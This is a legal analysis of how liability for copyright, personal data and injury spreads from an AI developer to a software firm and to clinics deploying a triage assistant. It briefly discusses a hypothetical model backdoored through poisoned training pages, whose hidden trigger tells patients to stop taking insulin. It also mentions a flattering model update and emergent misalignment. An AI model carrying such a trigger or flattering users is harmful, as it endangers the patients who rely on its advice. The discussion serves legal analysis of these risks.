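In the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors complained that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, and it kept a large central library of digital copies. The judge treated training and the library as different uses. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026), the June 2025 ruling found that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, the American exception for certain kinds of unlicensed copying, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in the library was not. The judge also found that buying a book later did not excuse having pirated it.

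This helps deployers, because the surviving claim concerned Anthropic's library, which customers never receive. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to destroy any model, so customers could keep using its models. The judge questioned why the deal did not make Anthropic delete copies from Books3, another pirated collection (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*), but that question also concerned files rather than model weights.

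A settlement doesn't bind other courts, and another judge has rejected a fair use defence for training. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, trained a legal research tool on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by its competitor Thomson Reuters. Kochetkov writes that the court considered the use commercial and not transformative, and recognised a market for licensing training data. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, an appeals court has since ruled against Ross as well, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

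Ross has gone out of business. When a developer closes, a copyright owner may look for someone else to sue, such as a former customer that still runs the software. But the developer's closure doesn't strengthen the case for making innocent users pay.

The next important ruling concerns a supplier of training data. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to decide on 17 December 2026 whether LAION, a non-profit association, infringed a photographer's copyright by building a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). LAION won in the lower courts. If it loses now, developers that used the dataset will face the same question as the clinics in version C, but one step earlier in the supply chain.

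### A presumption that later models are tainted

Mukherjee and Chang worry that developers could hide copying by training one model on the output of another. Suppose a developer trains model 1 on pirated medical textbooks and has it write ten million practice questions. A filter removes any question that closely resembles a textbook, and the developer trains model 2 only on the rest. Most of model 2's medical knowledge may come from the textbooks, but a publisher that compares its answers with the books will find nothing similar enough to support a complaint. American courts usually ask whether the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar, and the publisher would be unable to show substantial similarity.

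The proposed remedy borrows from the "fruit of the poisonous tree". It has five steps:

1. A court rules that the developer trained model 1 by copying works without permission, and that neither fair use nor another defence excuses it. An accusation is not enough.
2. The copyright owner offers initial proof that model 2 is "principally derived" from model 1. This covers a model that starts from model 1's weights, merges them with others, or learns by imitating model 1, which engineers call distillation. It also covers a model for which model 1 wrote a material part of the training data. If a model consists of separate components, the taint may attach to only some of them.
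3. The court presumes that model 2 is tainted. Its developer must produce evidence to the contrary, and Mukherjee and Chang think it should also have to persuade the court, because it holds the records.
4. The developer can answer in two ways. It can prove a clean lineage with licences, a history of the model's versions and lists of every dataset. Or it can prove that it has purged the taint, either by retraining from scratch on lawful data or by removing model 1's influence in a way that independent auditors can verify. Filtering the output doesn't count.
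5. If the developer proves neither, the court chooses a remedy in proportion to the harm. It can ban a single component, impose a temporary ban like the head-start injunctions of trade secret law, or order royalties and the payment of profits. Destruction of the model is for exceptional cases.

American patent law already has a rule similar to the third step. If the owner of a patented manufacturing process can't find out how a rival made a product, the rival may have to prove that it used a different process. Mukherjee and Chang prefer their presumption to Lemley's three factors because they doubt that a court could assess anyone's state of mind, or the contribution of a single book, after several generations of models.

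The proposal has some gaps even when every defendant is a developer. It is unclear how much synthetic data is a "material" part, and courts might reasonably disagree about a model that got 5% of its training text from model 1. The first step is also harder if different companies built the two models. A judgment normally binds only the parties to the case and those closely connected with them, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. The company that built model 2 never had a chance to argue that the copying done to train model 1 was fair use, and it would surely ask for one.

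*Bartz* would be a doubtful trigger too, because it settled before a final judgment and the judge had treated the pirated library separately from the training. Mukherjee and Chang would still treat a model as poisonous if its developer trained it on pirated books from a permanent library. Extending the taint from the library to the model is a policy choice that the ruling does not require.

The proposal can reach a defendant that trains nothing. Suppose a court rules against the AI company in January. The software firm made the triage assistant by fine-tuning that company's model, so the assistant starts from the tainted weights and clearly meets the second step. In March the publishers sue both the firm and the clinics. Under the proposal, using a tainted model commercially is unlawful unless someone rebuts the presumption, and the rule applies to the model regardless of who runs it.

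The clinics can't rebut anything because they have no list of datasets to produce and, with hosted access, can't retrain the model. Their best hope is that the AI company hands over its records, but it might refuse because the records contain trade secrets or would help other claimants. The clinics would then lose because another company withheld its records.

This undermines the main justification for the presumption, which is that the burden should fall on whoever holds the evidence. That reasoning fits the AI company and, to some extent, the software firm, which chose the model it built on and could have demanded records before signing. It hardly fits the clinics. Mukherjee and Chang say courts could reduce damages for innocent infringers and consider how much they had come to rely on the model, but these protections apply only after the clinics have lost.

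A small change would fix most of this. The presumption could apply only to companies that trained or altered a model, while a deployer would have to identify its supplier and pass on any court order. Balganesh's cut-off at judgment is compatible with this change and would protect deployers that acquired their copy before January.

### Whether a later repair cures unlawful training

Developers often respond to complaints by adding filters that block certain answers, or by using machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither can cure unlawful training.

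Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that repairing a model trained on pirated books does not remove the developer's liability, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the books. They hold this view even under the generous assumption that the repaired model gives every possible answer to every prompt with exactly the same probability as a model retrained without the books. They compare the repair to returning stolen property, which may reduce a thief's punishment but does not undo the theft.

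This is mostly right about the developer, because a filter added in June can't change what the developer copied in January. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, whereas the judge in *Bartz* held that training on lawfully obtained books did not. This difference matters less in version C, where the books were pirated.

The same argument helps the clinics. If the wrong was complete in January, the developer committed it and the clinics had no part in it. Someone who buys bread from a baker does not share the baker's fine for an earlier theft of flour. To hold the clinics liable, a publisher needs to show that the clinics committed a separate wrong, or that a rule makes them liable for the developer's.

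The further wrong may be that the weights are themselves a copy. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that they may be, because they are a permanent file from which a machine can recover the protected text. They cite an American case in which data files for a computer game counted as infringing because they contained instructions for recreating protected material. If this is correct, a filter doesn't help, because the text is still in the weights.

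This second argument is much stronger against filters than against real unlearning. If nobody can recover the textbook from the repaired weights by any method, it is hard to see how they still contain it. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume only that the repaired model's answers match those of a clean one, and such a model might still have traces of the textbook in its weights that an expert could extract. Whether such traces remain is a technical question, and the answer may differ between models. The London judge would presumably want evidence of them before calling the weights a copy.

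They also point out that a developer may have broken a contract, such as a website's terms of use, even where copyright law allows the training. But in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, one of the cases they rely on, the court contrasted copyright, which binds everyone, with a contract, which generally affects only the people who made it. This makes the contract argument weaker against deployers like the clinics, which never agreed to the website's terms.

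A repair still matters to deployers. It makes the assistant less likely to print a page of a textbook, which is the clinics' main legal risk, and it might persuade a court that a ban is unnecessary. However, it does not prove that the training was lawful.

### A formal definition of a blameless user

A careful clinic could still publish a copied passage, because it can't compare every answer with every book. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) starts from the premise that strict liability for copying may be unjust when a user has no practical way to tell whether an answer infringes, and asks what a developer could guarantee to such a user.

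The name comes from a practice in the software industry. A company that wants to make a program compatible with a rival's may have it written in a "clean room", by engineers who know what the program should do but have never seen the rival's code. Any similarity between the two programs then can't be the result of those engineers copying the code.

Cohen compares two worlds. In the real world, a developer trains a model on data that includes a copyrighted work, and a user writes something with the model's help. The clean-room world is the same, except that the developer trains the model without the work or anything derived from it. Cohen considers a user blameless if they would be very unlikely to reproduce the work in the clean-room world. If a blameless user reproduces it in the real world, Cohen blames the model.

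Under this definition, a training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in the real world. A user who can tolerate a risk of κ then knows how careful to be. The guarantee is much less help to someone who asks the model to print a named textbook chapter, because they are trying to copy.

Cohen proves that a known training method, differential privacy, can meet this standard. It adds random noise during training so that no single item has much effect on the finished model. In the simplest version, removing one item changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a larger ε means weaker protection. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20. Suppose a clinic would reproduce a given textbook passage once in a million uses if the book were not in the training data. With the book included,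 it would do so at most about 20 times in a million.

The guarantee depends on the data containing very few versions of each work. If ten items derive from the same textbook, the factor becomes e^30, or about ten trillion, and the guarantee is worthless. Cohen therefore requires a "golden" dataset, with such extra versions removed. He accepts the criticism that this is unrealistic for the huge datasets used to train general-purpose models, although it may be possible in narrower settings. A developer would also have to work out which items derive from which works, which is partly a legal judgement.

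An earlier definition, near access-freeness, is weaker. It requires that, for any one prompt, the model be at most 2^k times as likely to reproduce a work as a "safe" model trained without it. Cohen shows that this can fail badly, because a model that meets the definition may still leak k bits of its training data with each prompt. A passage of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits, so if k is 10, a user who knows nothing about the passage could recover it word for word with a fixed series of 800 prompts. Cohen calls a model that allows this "tainted", a term that refers to what the model can do, not to whether its training was lawful.

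Clean-room protection is not currently a defence in any court. It also wouldn't address a publisher's objection to the piracy itself, since a model could reveal nothing from the books it was trained on even if the copies were stolen. It is useful to the liability debate because it separates two causes of copying that a court would otherwise have to disentangle afterwards. A patient who pastes half a page of a textbook into the assistant and asks for the rest has caused the copying, whereas training is the cause if the patient describes a cough and gets a page of the same textbook.

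### Personal data in a trained model

The patients whose forum posts the developer scraped have a different claim. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for any use of personal data. This duty applies to each "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A developer and a clinic may be separate controllers.

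Regulators first had to settle whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, so unlawful training does not affect whether using the model afterwards is lawful. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, rejected this general answer and said regulators must judge case by case. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data by asking it questions, is insignificant. A developer's claim of anonymity is not enough by itself.

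The Board then describes three situations in which a developer had no legal basis for its training:

- **The developer uses the model itself, and personal data remain in it.** Whether the earlier wrong makes the later use unlawful depends on the case. If the developer relies on a legitimate interest, the regulator should count the unlawful training against it when weighing that interest against people's rights.
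- **Another organisation uses the model, and personal data remain in it.** The regulator examines each controller separately. It should consider whether the deployer made an appropriate assessment of how the developer had trained the model.
- **The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use. If a deployer then feeds in new personal data, such as a patient's message, the law covers that data, but the unlawful training should not count against it.

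The clinics in version C are probably in the second situation. The EDPB expects a deployer to check where the training data came from, in particular whether it came from a data breach or whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The check should be more thorough when the risk to the people in the data is greater. Health posts are sensitive, so the clinics would have to do more than a shop that uses the same model to describe shoes. For some high-risk systems, the supplier must sign a declaration that the system complies with EU data protection law. A regulator can take the declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

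A deployer that relies on a legitimate interest must also weigh the harm its own use could do to the people in the data. A filter that stops the assistant from repeating a forum post would count in the deployer's favour, especially if the clinics can't switch it off.

This resembles inquiry notice more than taint. The deployer is responsible for failing to ask, or for going ahead despite a public ruling it could not have missed. A clinic can meet this duty by reading regulators' decisions and writing to its supplier, neither of which requires access to the weights. The Board leaves open what happens if the clinics ask good questions and the developer lies. Treating them as if they had never asked would give other clinics little reason to ask.

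The third situation rewards a developer for anonymising its model, but it comes close to what Mukherjee and Chang call laundering. A developer could train on data it had no right to use, anonymise the model and sell it to customers who have no obligations to the people whose data was used. The difference is that the regulator can still punish the developer for the original training. Some national laws are stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision under which nobody may use data processed in breach of the data protection rules.

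The same disagreement appears outside AI in Austrian cases about CRIF, a credit reference agency that obtained people's details from an address dealer. The Austrian data protection authority reasoned that if the dealer had no right to pass the details on, CRIF had no right to use them. The court instead reviewed each controller separately and asked whether CRIF had its own legal basis for using them.

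Under a cascade, one unlawful step by the developer would decide the clinics' case, however carefully they behaved. Patients could use this rule easily, because they would have to prove only the first wrong. They would have to prove more under separate review, but a regulator could then distinguish a clinic that checked from one that ignored a published ruling. The EDPB's second situation is much closer to the court's approach, although the earlier wrong still counts in the balance. Separate review also suits AI better, because an address passes unchanged from one company to the next, while it may be uncertain whether a model retains anything of a forum post.

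### Deleting the model

The strongest remedy for unlawful training is to make a company delete the model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. According to the agency, the company had misled users about facial recognition and used some of their photos to develop the technology, which it then sold to other businesses. Everalbum had to delete photos from closed accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with the users' photos. The FTC wanted to stop companies from keeping the benefit of data they had no right to use.

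Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, deployed facial recognition from outside suppliers to look for shoplifters, and it often accused innocent customers. In 2023 the FTC ordered it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed with them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The order therefore extended the duty to delete from the deployer back to its suppliers. The FTC obtained most such orders through settlements, and courts have had little chance to test their limits.

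The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says a regulator may order a developer to erase unlawfully used data. If it isn't possible to erase only part of the dataset, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The regulator must consider whether such an order is proportionate, and may take into account whether retraining would solve the problem. Copyright owners have asked American courts for similar orders. Getty asked for every version of Stable Diffusion trained on its pictures to be destroyed, and *The New York Times* asked for the same for all GPT models that incorporate its work.

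Daniel Wilf-Townsend, an American law professor, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that ordering a company to delete a model can be grossly disproportionate. The company may have to destroy a model because some of its training data were unlawful, even if those data were few and did not improve the model. He would keep the remedy because it deters wrongdoing and can stop ongoing harm. But he would have courts consider how culpable the defendant was, whom the order would hurt, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

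Suppose the publishers in version C lost $3 million in licence fees, and the developer has 10,000 business customers that would each spend $20,000 on replacing the model. Deletion would cost those customers $200 million, not counting the developer's own loss or the effect on patients who can't use the assistant in the meantime. The publishers would receive none of that money. The threat of deletion might still help them negotiate, because the developer might pay far more than $3 million to avoid it.

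Everalbum's models performed only one kind of task, and replacing them was presumably much cheaper than replacing a leading general-purpose model. But if a developer built a small model almost entirely from stolen patient records, and the model kept revealing those records, inconvenience to its customers would be a poor reason to leave it running.

The burden would also fall unevenly on deployers. An order against the developer would immediately cut off customers who use the hosted model, but not those who have downloaded it. The clinics could therefore lose their assistant while a competitor with its own copy of the weights keeps using the model. Under the GDPR, a developer that has to erase personal data may also have to notify everyone it gave the data to, but this helps only if the developer knows who downloaded the model.

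A court could reduce the damage by giving customers time. It might immediately bar the developer from signing new customers, but let existing ones keep using the model for six months and make the developer pay the publishers a royalty for that period. The clinics could then test a replacement on the same cases before switching. A sudden switch is risky because the new model may understate symptoms that the old one handled well. If the model is still exposing patients' private posts, however, six months is too long, and the clinics would need another way to handle triage while they find a new supplier.

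## Injury caused by a defective model inside another firm's product

A patient hurt by a triage assistant's bad advice would usually seek compensation under product liability, the law on harm from defective products. American courts have held for decades that a shop can be strictly liable for a defect that only the manufacturer could have caused.

In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car dealer could be strictly liable for a defective car, as well as the manufacturer. Chester Vandermark had bought a new Ford from a local dealer. About six weeks later he lost control of it on a freeway and hit a light post, injuring himself and his sister. They blamed the brakes. The court reasoned that the dealer may be the only company an injured person can sue, and that dealers can press manufacturers to make safer cars. It also reasoned that Ford and the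 dealer could settle who paid between themselves, because they did business together regularly.

Ford argued that its dealers did the last checks on each car. The court replied that the maker of a finished product can't escape liability by blaming the dealer, or by tracing the defect to a part another company supplied. The software firm in the clinic example is in much the same position, so it can't defeat a patient's claim just by showing that the AI company trained the model badly.

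The clinics look more like the dealer, but they have much less influence over their supplier. A small clinic may never speak to the AI company. American courts also usually treat medical care as a service, while strict liability applies to sellers of products. For this reason, Pennsylvania's highest court refused in 1995 to hold a hospital and a surgeon strictly liable for a defective jaw implant. The assistant is harder to classify because patients use it themselves, with no doctor involved. If a court treated it as part of the clinics' medical service, patients would have to prove that the clinics were negligent.

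### Limits on a seller's liability

Under the component-parts rule, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was itself defective, or if the company played a substantial role in integrating the part and the integration made the finished product defective. It isn't liable merely because somebody builds a sound part into a dangerous product.

The developer could use this rule in version A, where training taught the model to reassure people. It would argue that a calming tone is harmless in most products and became dangerous only when the software firm used the model for triage. The patient would reply that people ask general-purpose models about their health all the time, so a model that understates symptoms is defective in any product. The developer's argument is much weaker in version B, where a hidden trigger makes the model tell patients to stop taking insulin, because no product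 needs a part that does that.

Some states have a sealed-container defence for sellers who pass on a product as they received it, such as a grocer who can't open every tin. Maryland's defence requires that the seller didn't know about the defect and couldn't have discovered it with reasonable care. If the clinics count as sellers, the defence would fit them well in version B, because ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the trigger. It would fit them less well in version A, because a set of written test cases might have revealed the problem. The software firm could hardly use the defence, because it changed the product. The comparison with a sealed tin is also weak for a hosted model, because the developer can change the model after the sale.

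Texas protects sellers more broadly. A seller that didn't make the product is generally not liable unless the victim proves an exception, for example that the seller altered the product, helped to design it or knew about the defect. In version A, clinics that had added an instruction such as "avoid alarming patients" might lose this protection. In version B they would probably keep it, unless the manufacturer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, in which case the Texas statute lets the victim sue the seller.

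### A model as a component

An American court has considered whether a company that supplied AI technology could be liable for another company's chatbot. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models before starting the company.

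In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Garcia also alleged that Google had supplied the underlying technology and played a substantial part in building it into the app. The judge accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if this was true.

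The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling is useful to patients, but it doesn't show that every developer is liable for every product built on its model. An AI company that sells the same access to thousands of customers has a much looser connection to the triage assistant than Google allegedly had to Character.AI. The connection would be closer if the AI company's engineers had helped the software firm adapt the model for triage.

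### Software under the EU's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several questions that American courts still decide case by case. It replaces a law from 1985, and its definition of a product includes software. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The patient's claim is therefore the same whether the clinics rent the model or hold a copy.

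According to the recitals, information is not a product. The EU's top court took a similar view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper. Its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

A developer might argue that its model's bad advice is also just information. This argument should fail for a triage assistant, because the recitals name AI systems as software that can cause damage through its execution, and this software exists to recommend what to do. The argument might be more likely to succeed if the assistant had accurately repeated a mistake from a textbook.

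Under the Directive, the manufacturer of the finished product is strictly liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. A component can be intangible, so a model can be one. In version A, the patient could claim the full amount from either the software firm or the AI company, and no contract between the companies could limit that claim. The AI company has a defence if the defect comes from the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions. This defence might succeed, for example, if the firm had ordered a version of the model that never worries anyone.

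In version B, the patient can claim the same amount even though a stranger planted the poisoned pages. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's security.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates they supply or authorise. If a developer's update makes a hosted model flatter its users, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, and the triage assistant becomes dangerous as a result, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

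The position is less clear for downloaded weights. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anybody install it. Under the recitals, manufacturers should not be liable for a missing security update if they supplied one and the owner failed to install it.

The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm built its assistant on a model that volunteers had released, the firm, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects. A large company that gives away weights to attract customers would have trouble using this exemption, because free supply can still be commercial. Some published models may also not qualify, because the recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

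A company that builds a small enterprise's software into its product can also agree by contract not to recover compensation from that enterprise. A leading AI developer wouldn't qualify, but a ten-person company that supplied the assistant's speech recognition could. An injured patient could still sue the small company directly.

### Which deployers the Directive reaches

The clinics' liability depends largely on whose name appears on the assistant. A company that puts its own name on a product, and so presents itself as the manufacturer, has the manufacturer's liability. If the clinics call the assistant "the Riverside Clinics Symptom Checker" on their website and name no other company, they could be strictly liable for a defect from pretraining that they had no way to find. Keeping the software firm's name on the assistant would make this less likely.

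The clinics would also be manufacturers if they developed an AI system for their own use, or if they substantially modified the assistant outside the original manufacturer's control and then offered it to patients.

Clinics that change nothing might still be distributors, a category that covers other businesses in the chain that supply a product for use. A distributor becomes liable if the patient can't identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the distributor for help, and gets no answer within a month. The distributor can answer by naming such a company or the distributor that supplied it with the product. This is easy if the software firm is in Munich. If the clinics bought the assistant directly from an American firm with no importer or representative in the EU, they may have nobody to name.

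Denmark plans to go further, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws. Once a victim has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, a Danish distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. Reed Smith questions whether Denmark can do this, because the Directive generally forbids countries from setting stricter or milder rules.

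The clinics' best argument is that they provide care rather than supply products, since the Directive doesn't apply to services as such. In 2011 the EU's top court ruled on a case from Besançon, where a faulty heated mattress had burned a patient during surgery. It held that the old Directive didn't cover a hospital that had merely used the mattress, but that France could make the hospital liable without fault under its own law. If courts follow this reasoning, the clinics could be strictly liable in one country and liable only for negligence in another.

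A business that uses AI only internally is mostly outside the Directive too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. She doesn't put a product on the market, but she remains liable for mistakes in her letters under the ordinary rules.

Those ordinary rules usually require fault, and what a deployer knew can be decisive. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google had a duty to act once it knew that its search box was suggesting defamatory phrases. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, think the same principle applies to both developers and deployers of language models. Clinics that ignored a warning about the assistant would therefore be in a weak legal position.

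### Proof, hidden defects and the losses covered

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so is a reason to find it defective. This arguably applies to a triage assistant. Under the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line advising patients to see a doctor would not be enough by itself.

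Patients still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

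According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. In version A, the patient therefore wouldn't need to trace the bad advice to a reward signal, and poor results on a set of test cases might be enough. Version B is harder to prove, because the assistant would behave normally in almost every test. The patient would probably need a record of the original conversation to reproduce the dangerous answer.

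A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. A software firm that had never heard of backdoor scanners couldn't use this defence if a published scanner would have found the backdoor. It would have a better chance if every known method would have missed it.

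The relevant time can include the whole period the manufacturer controls the product, so the standard may rise as scanners improve. Countries may also remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A patient harmed by an undiscoverable backdoor might therefore get compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

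The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody uses for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with a case at JPMorgan, where customers bear the losses of the bank's AI agent. Those customers could not claim compensation under the Directive, and neither could the publishers or forum users in version C, or clinics that lose revenue because the assistant stops working.

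### When the new rules start

The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 law still covers older products, and Januschewsky notes that people disputed whether software was a product under that law. A model released in November 2026 could therefore stay under the old rules for years. Under the recitals, however, a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major update would bring the model under the Directive.

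EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many look likely to miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky, and the government published it on 27 October. In Austria, a consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December.

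A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country has put it into national law. A patient in Austria hurt by a new product in January might therefore have to rely on Austria's 1988 product liability act. Austrian courts would have to interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the act's wording allows.

### When a downstream firm becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act is a safety law and doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient, but courts will probably consider its duties when they decide how careful a company should have been. Most of those duties fall on "providers" (roughly, the companies that develop AI systems or models or offer them under their own name), and far fewer fall on deployers.

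Hacker and Holweg describe six ways a company further down the chain can become a provider. The software firm built the AI company's model into its assistant, which makes it the provider of the assistant but not of the model. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg would extend the rules on naming and modification to general-purpose models by analogy.

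The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the clinics dropped the software firm and set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, they would probably become the provider of a high-risk system without training a model.

The most common case is a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the firm becomes a provider of the modified model if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's AI Office had suggested this threshold.

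Very few firms will come near this threshold. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. The software firm fine-tunes it on 10,000 triage conversations of about 1,000 words or word fragments each, or 10 million in total. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per weight for each word or fragment, so a model with 100 billion weights would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸. The firm would have to do more than a million times as much training before it became a provider.

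Hacker and Holweg accept the threshold as a clear starting point but don't think it is enough, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a lot. One of their examples is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. They would add a short review of what could go wrong, and a firm would become a provider if either the threshold or the review showed a substantial change.

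Under their approach, new instructions or a link to a company's documents would rarely count as a substantial modification. Fine-tuning on biased data would count, and so would most reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the software firm trained the assistant to prefer reassuring answers, the firm would usually become a provider of the modified model, however little computing power it used. This approach seems a better test of danger, but it is less predictable because two careful reviewers could disagree about the same dataset.

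The table shows how these rules would probably apply to the clinics. Several answers depend on wording that courts have not yet interpreted.

| What the clinics do | Under the Directive | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the assistant under the software firm's name | Probably a distributor or a service provider | Deployer |
| Present it as their own product | Manufacturer | Provider, if it does emergency triage |
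| Change only its instructions | Usually no change of role | Usually no change of role |
| Fine-tune it without the maker's consent | Manufacturer, if the change is substantial | Provider, if the change is substantial |
| Use a general chatbot for emergency triage | Unclear, because the software itself hasn't changed | Provider |

### What developers must tell the firms below them

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that want to build on it enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do. The software firm is entitled to this documentation, but the clinics are not, because they don't integrate the model into anything. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

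Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of the content used to train it. Under the official template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most text. This could matter in version C, since a software firm that found a well-known pirate library in the summary would struggle to claim it had no warning. The summary would be of little help in version B, because a list of domains can't show that a few pages were poisoned.

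In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, explains that these duties began in August 2025, but that the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office has since asked several developers how they comply.

### Finding the fault after fine-tuning

If the assistant is defective, a court has to decide whether the defect came from the AI company's training or the software firm's. Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful answer, the firm that modified it should be liable. If the original model already produced it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer should be liable. If both contributed, each should be liable for the full damages.

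This works reasonably well for version A. Suppose the original model understates urgent symptoms in 2 of 1,000 test cases, and the fine-tuned assistant does so in 20. The fine-tuning made things worse, but the court would also have to decide whether 2 in 1,000 is itself a defect, since every model makes some mistakes. The court couldn't tell whether a particular patient would have received the same bad advice from the original model, though that seems unlikely given these figures.

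The test is much less useful for version B. Unless the tester happened to know the trigger, both models would pass and the test would not show where the backdoor came from. The original model may also no longer exist if the developer hosts it and has replaced it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary archive where developers could deposit original versions. They also propose a new law that would presume the original model was at fault if its developer had not deposited a copy, unless the developer could show otherwise.

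The Directive has a similar rule for companies that count as manufacturers only because they substantially modified a product. They are not liable if they prove that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. A garage that fits new brakes to a car can easily show that it didn't touch the airbag. This is hard to prove for a neural network, because full fine-tuning can change all of its weights. A company that used LoRA could show that its changes are in a separate add-on, but the add-on and the original weights produce each answer together.

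The Directive also treats a modification that the original manufacturer authorises as within that manufacturer's control. If the software firm fine-tunes a hosted model through the AI company's own service, the AI company has arguably authorised the change. It might then be unable to argue that its model was safe when it left the company. The software firm would still be liable as the maker of the finished assistant, so the patient could sue both companies.

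Hacker and Holweg want the two laws to match, so that any firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. This would be simpler for companies, but it makes sense only if the test for a substantial modification also considers risk, as theirs does. If courts relied on the Commission's computing threshold alone, almost no fine-tuning would count as substantial. A clinic could then make the assistant much more dangerous with a small dataset and still avoid a manufacturer's liability.

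### The argument over a second EU law

The Directive does not cover other kinds of loss, or deployers who are neither manufacturers nor distributors. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the AI's harmful output. This presumption could have applied to a deployer that ignored the instructions for a high-risk system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

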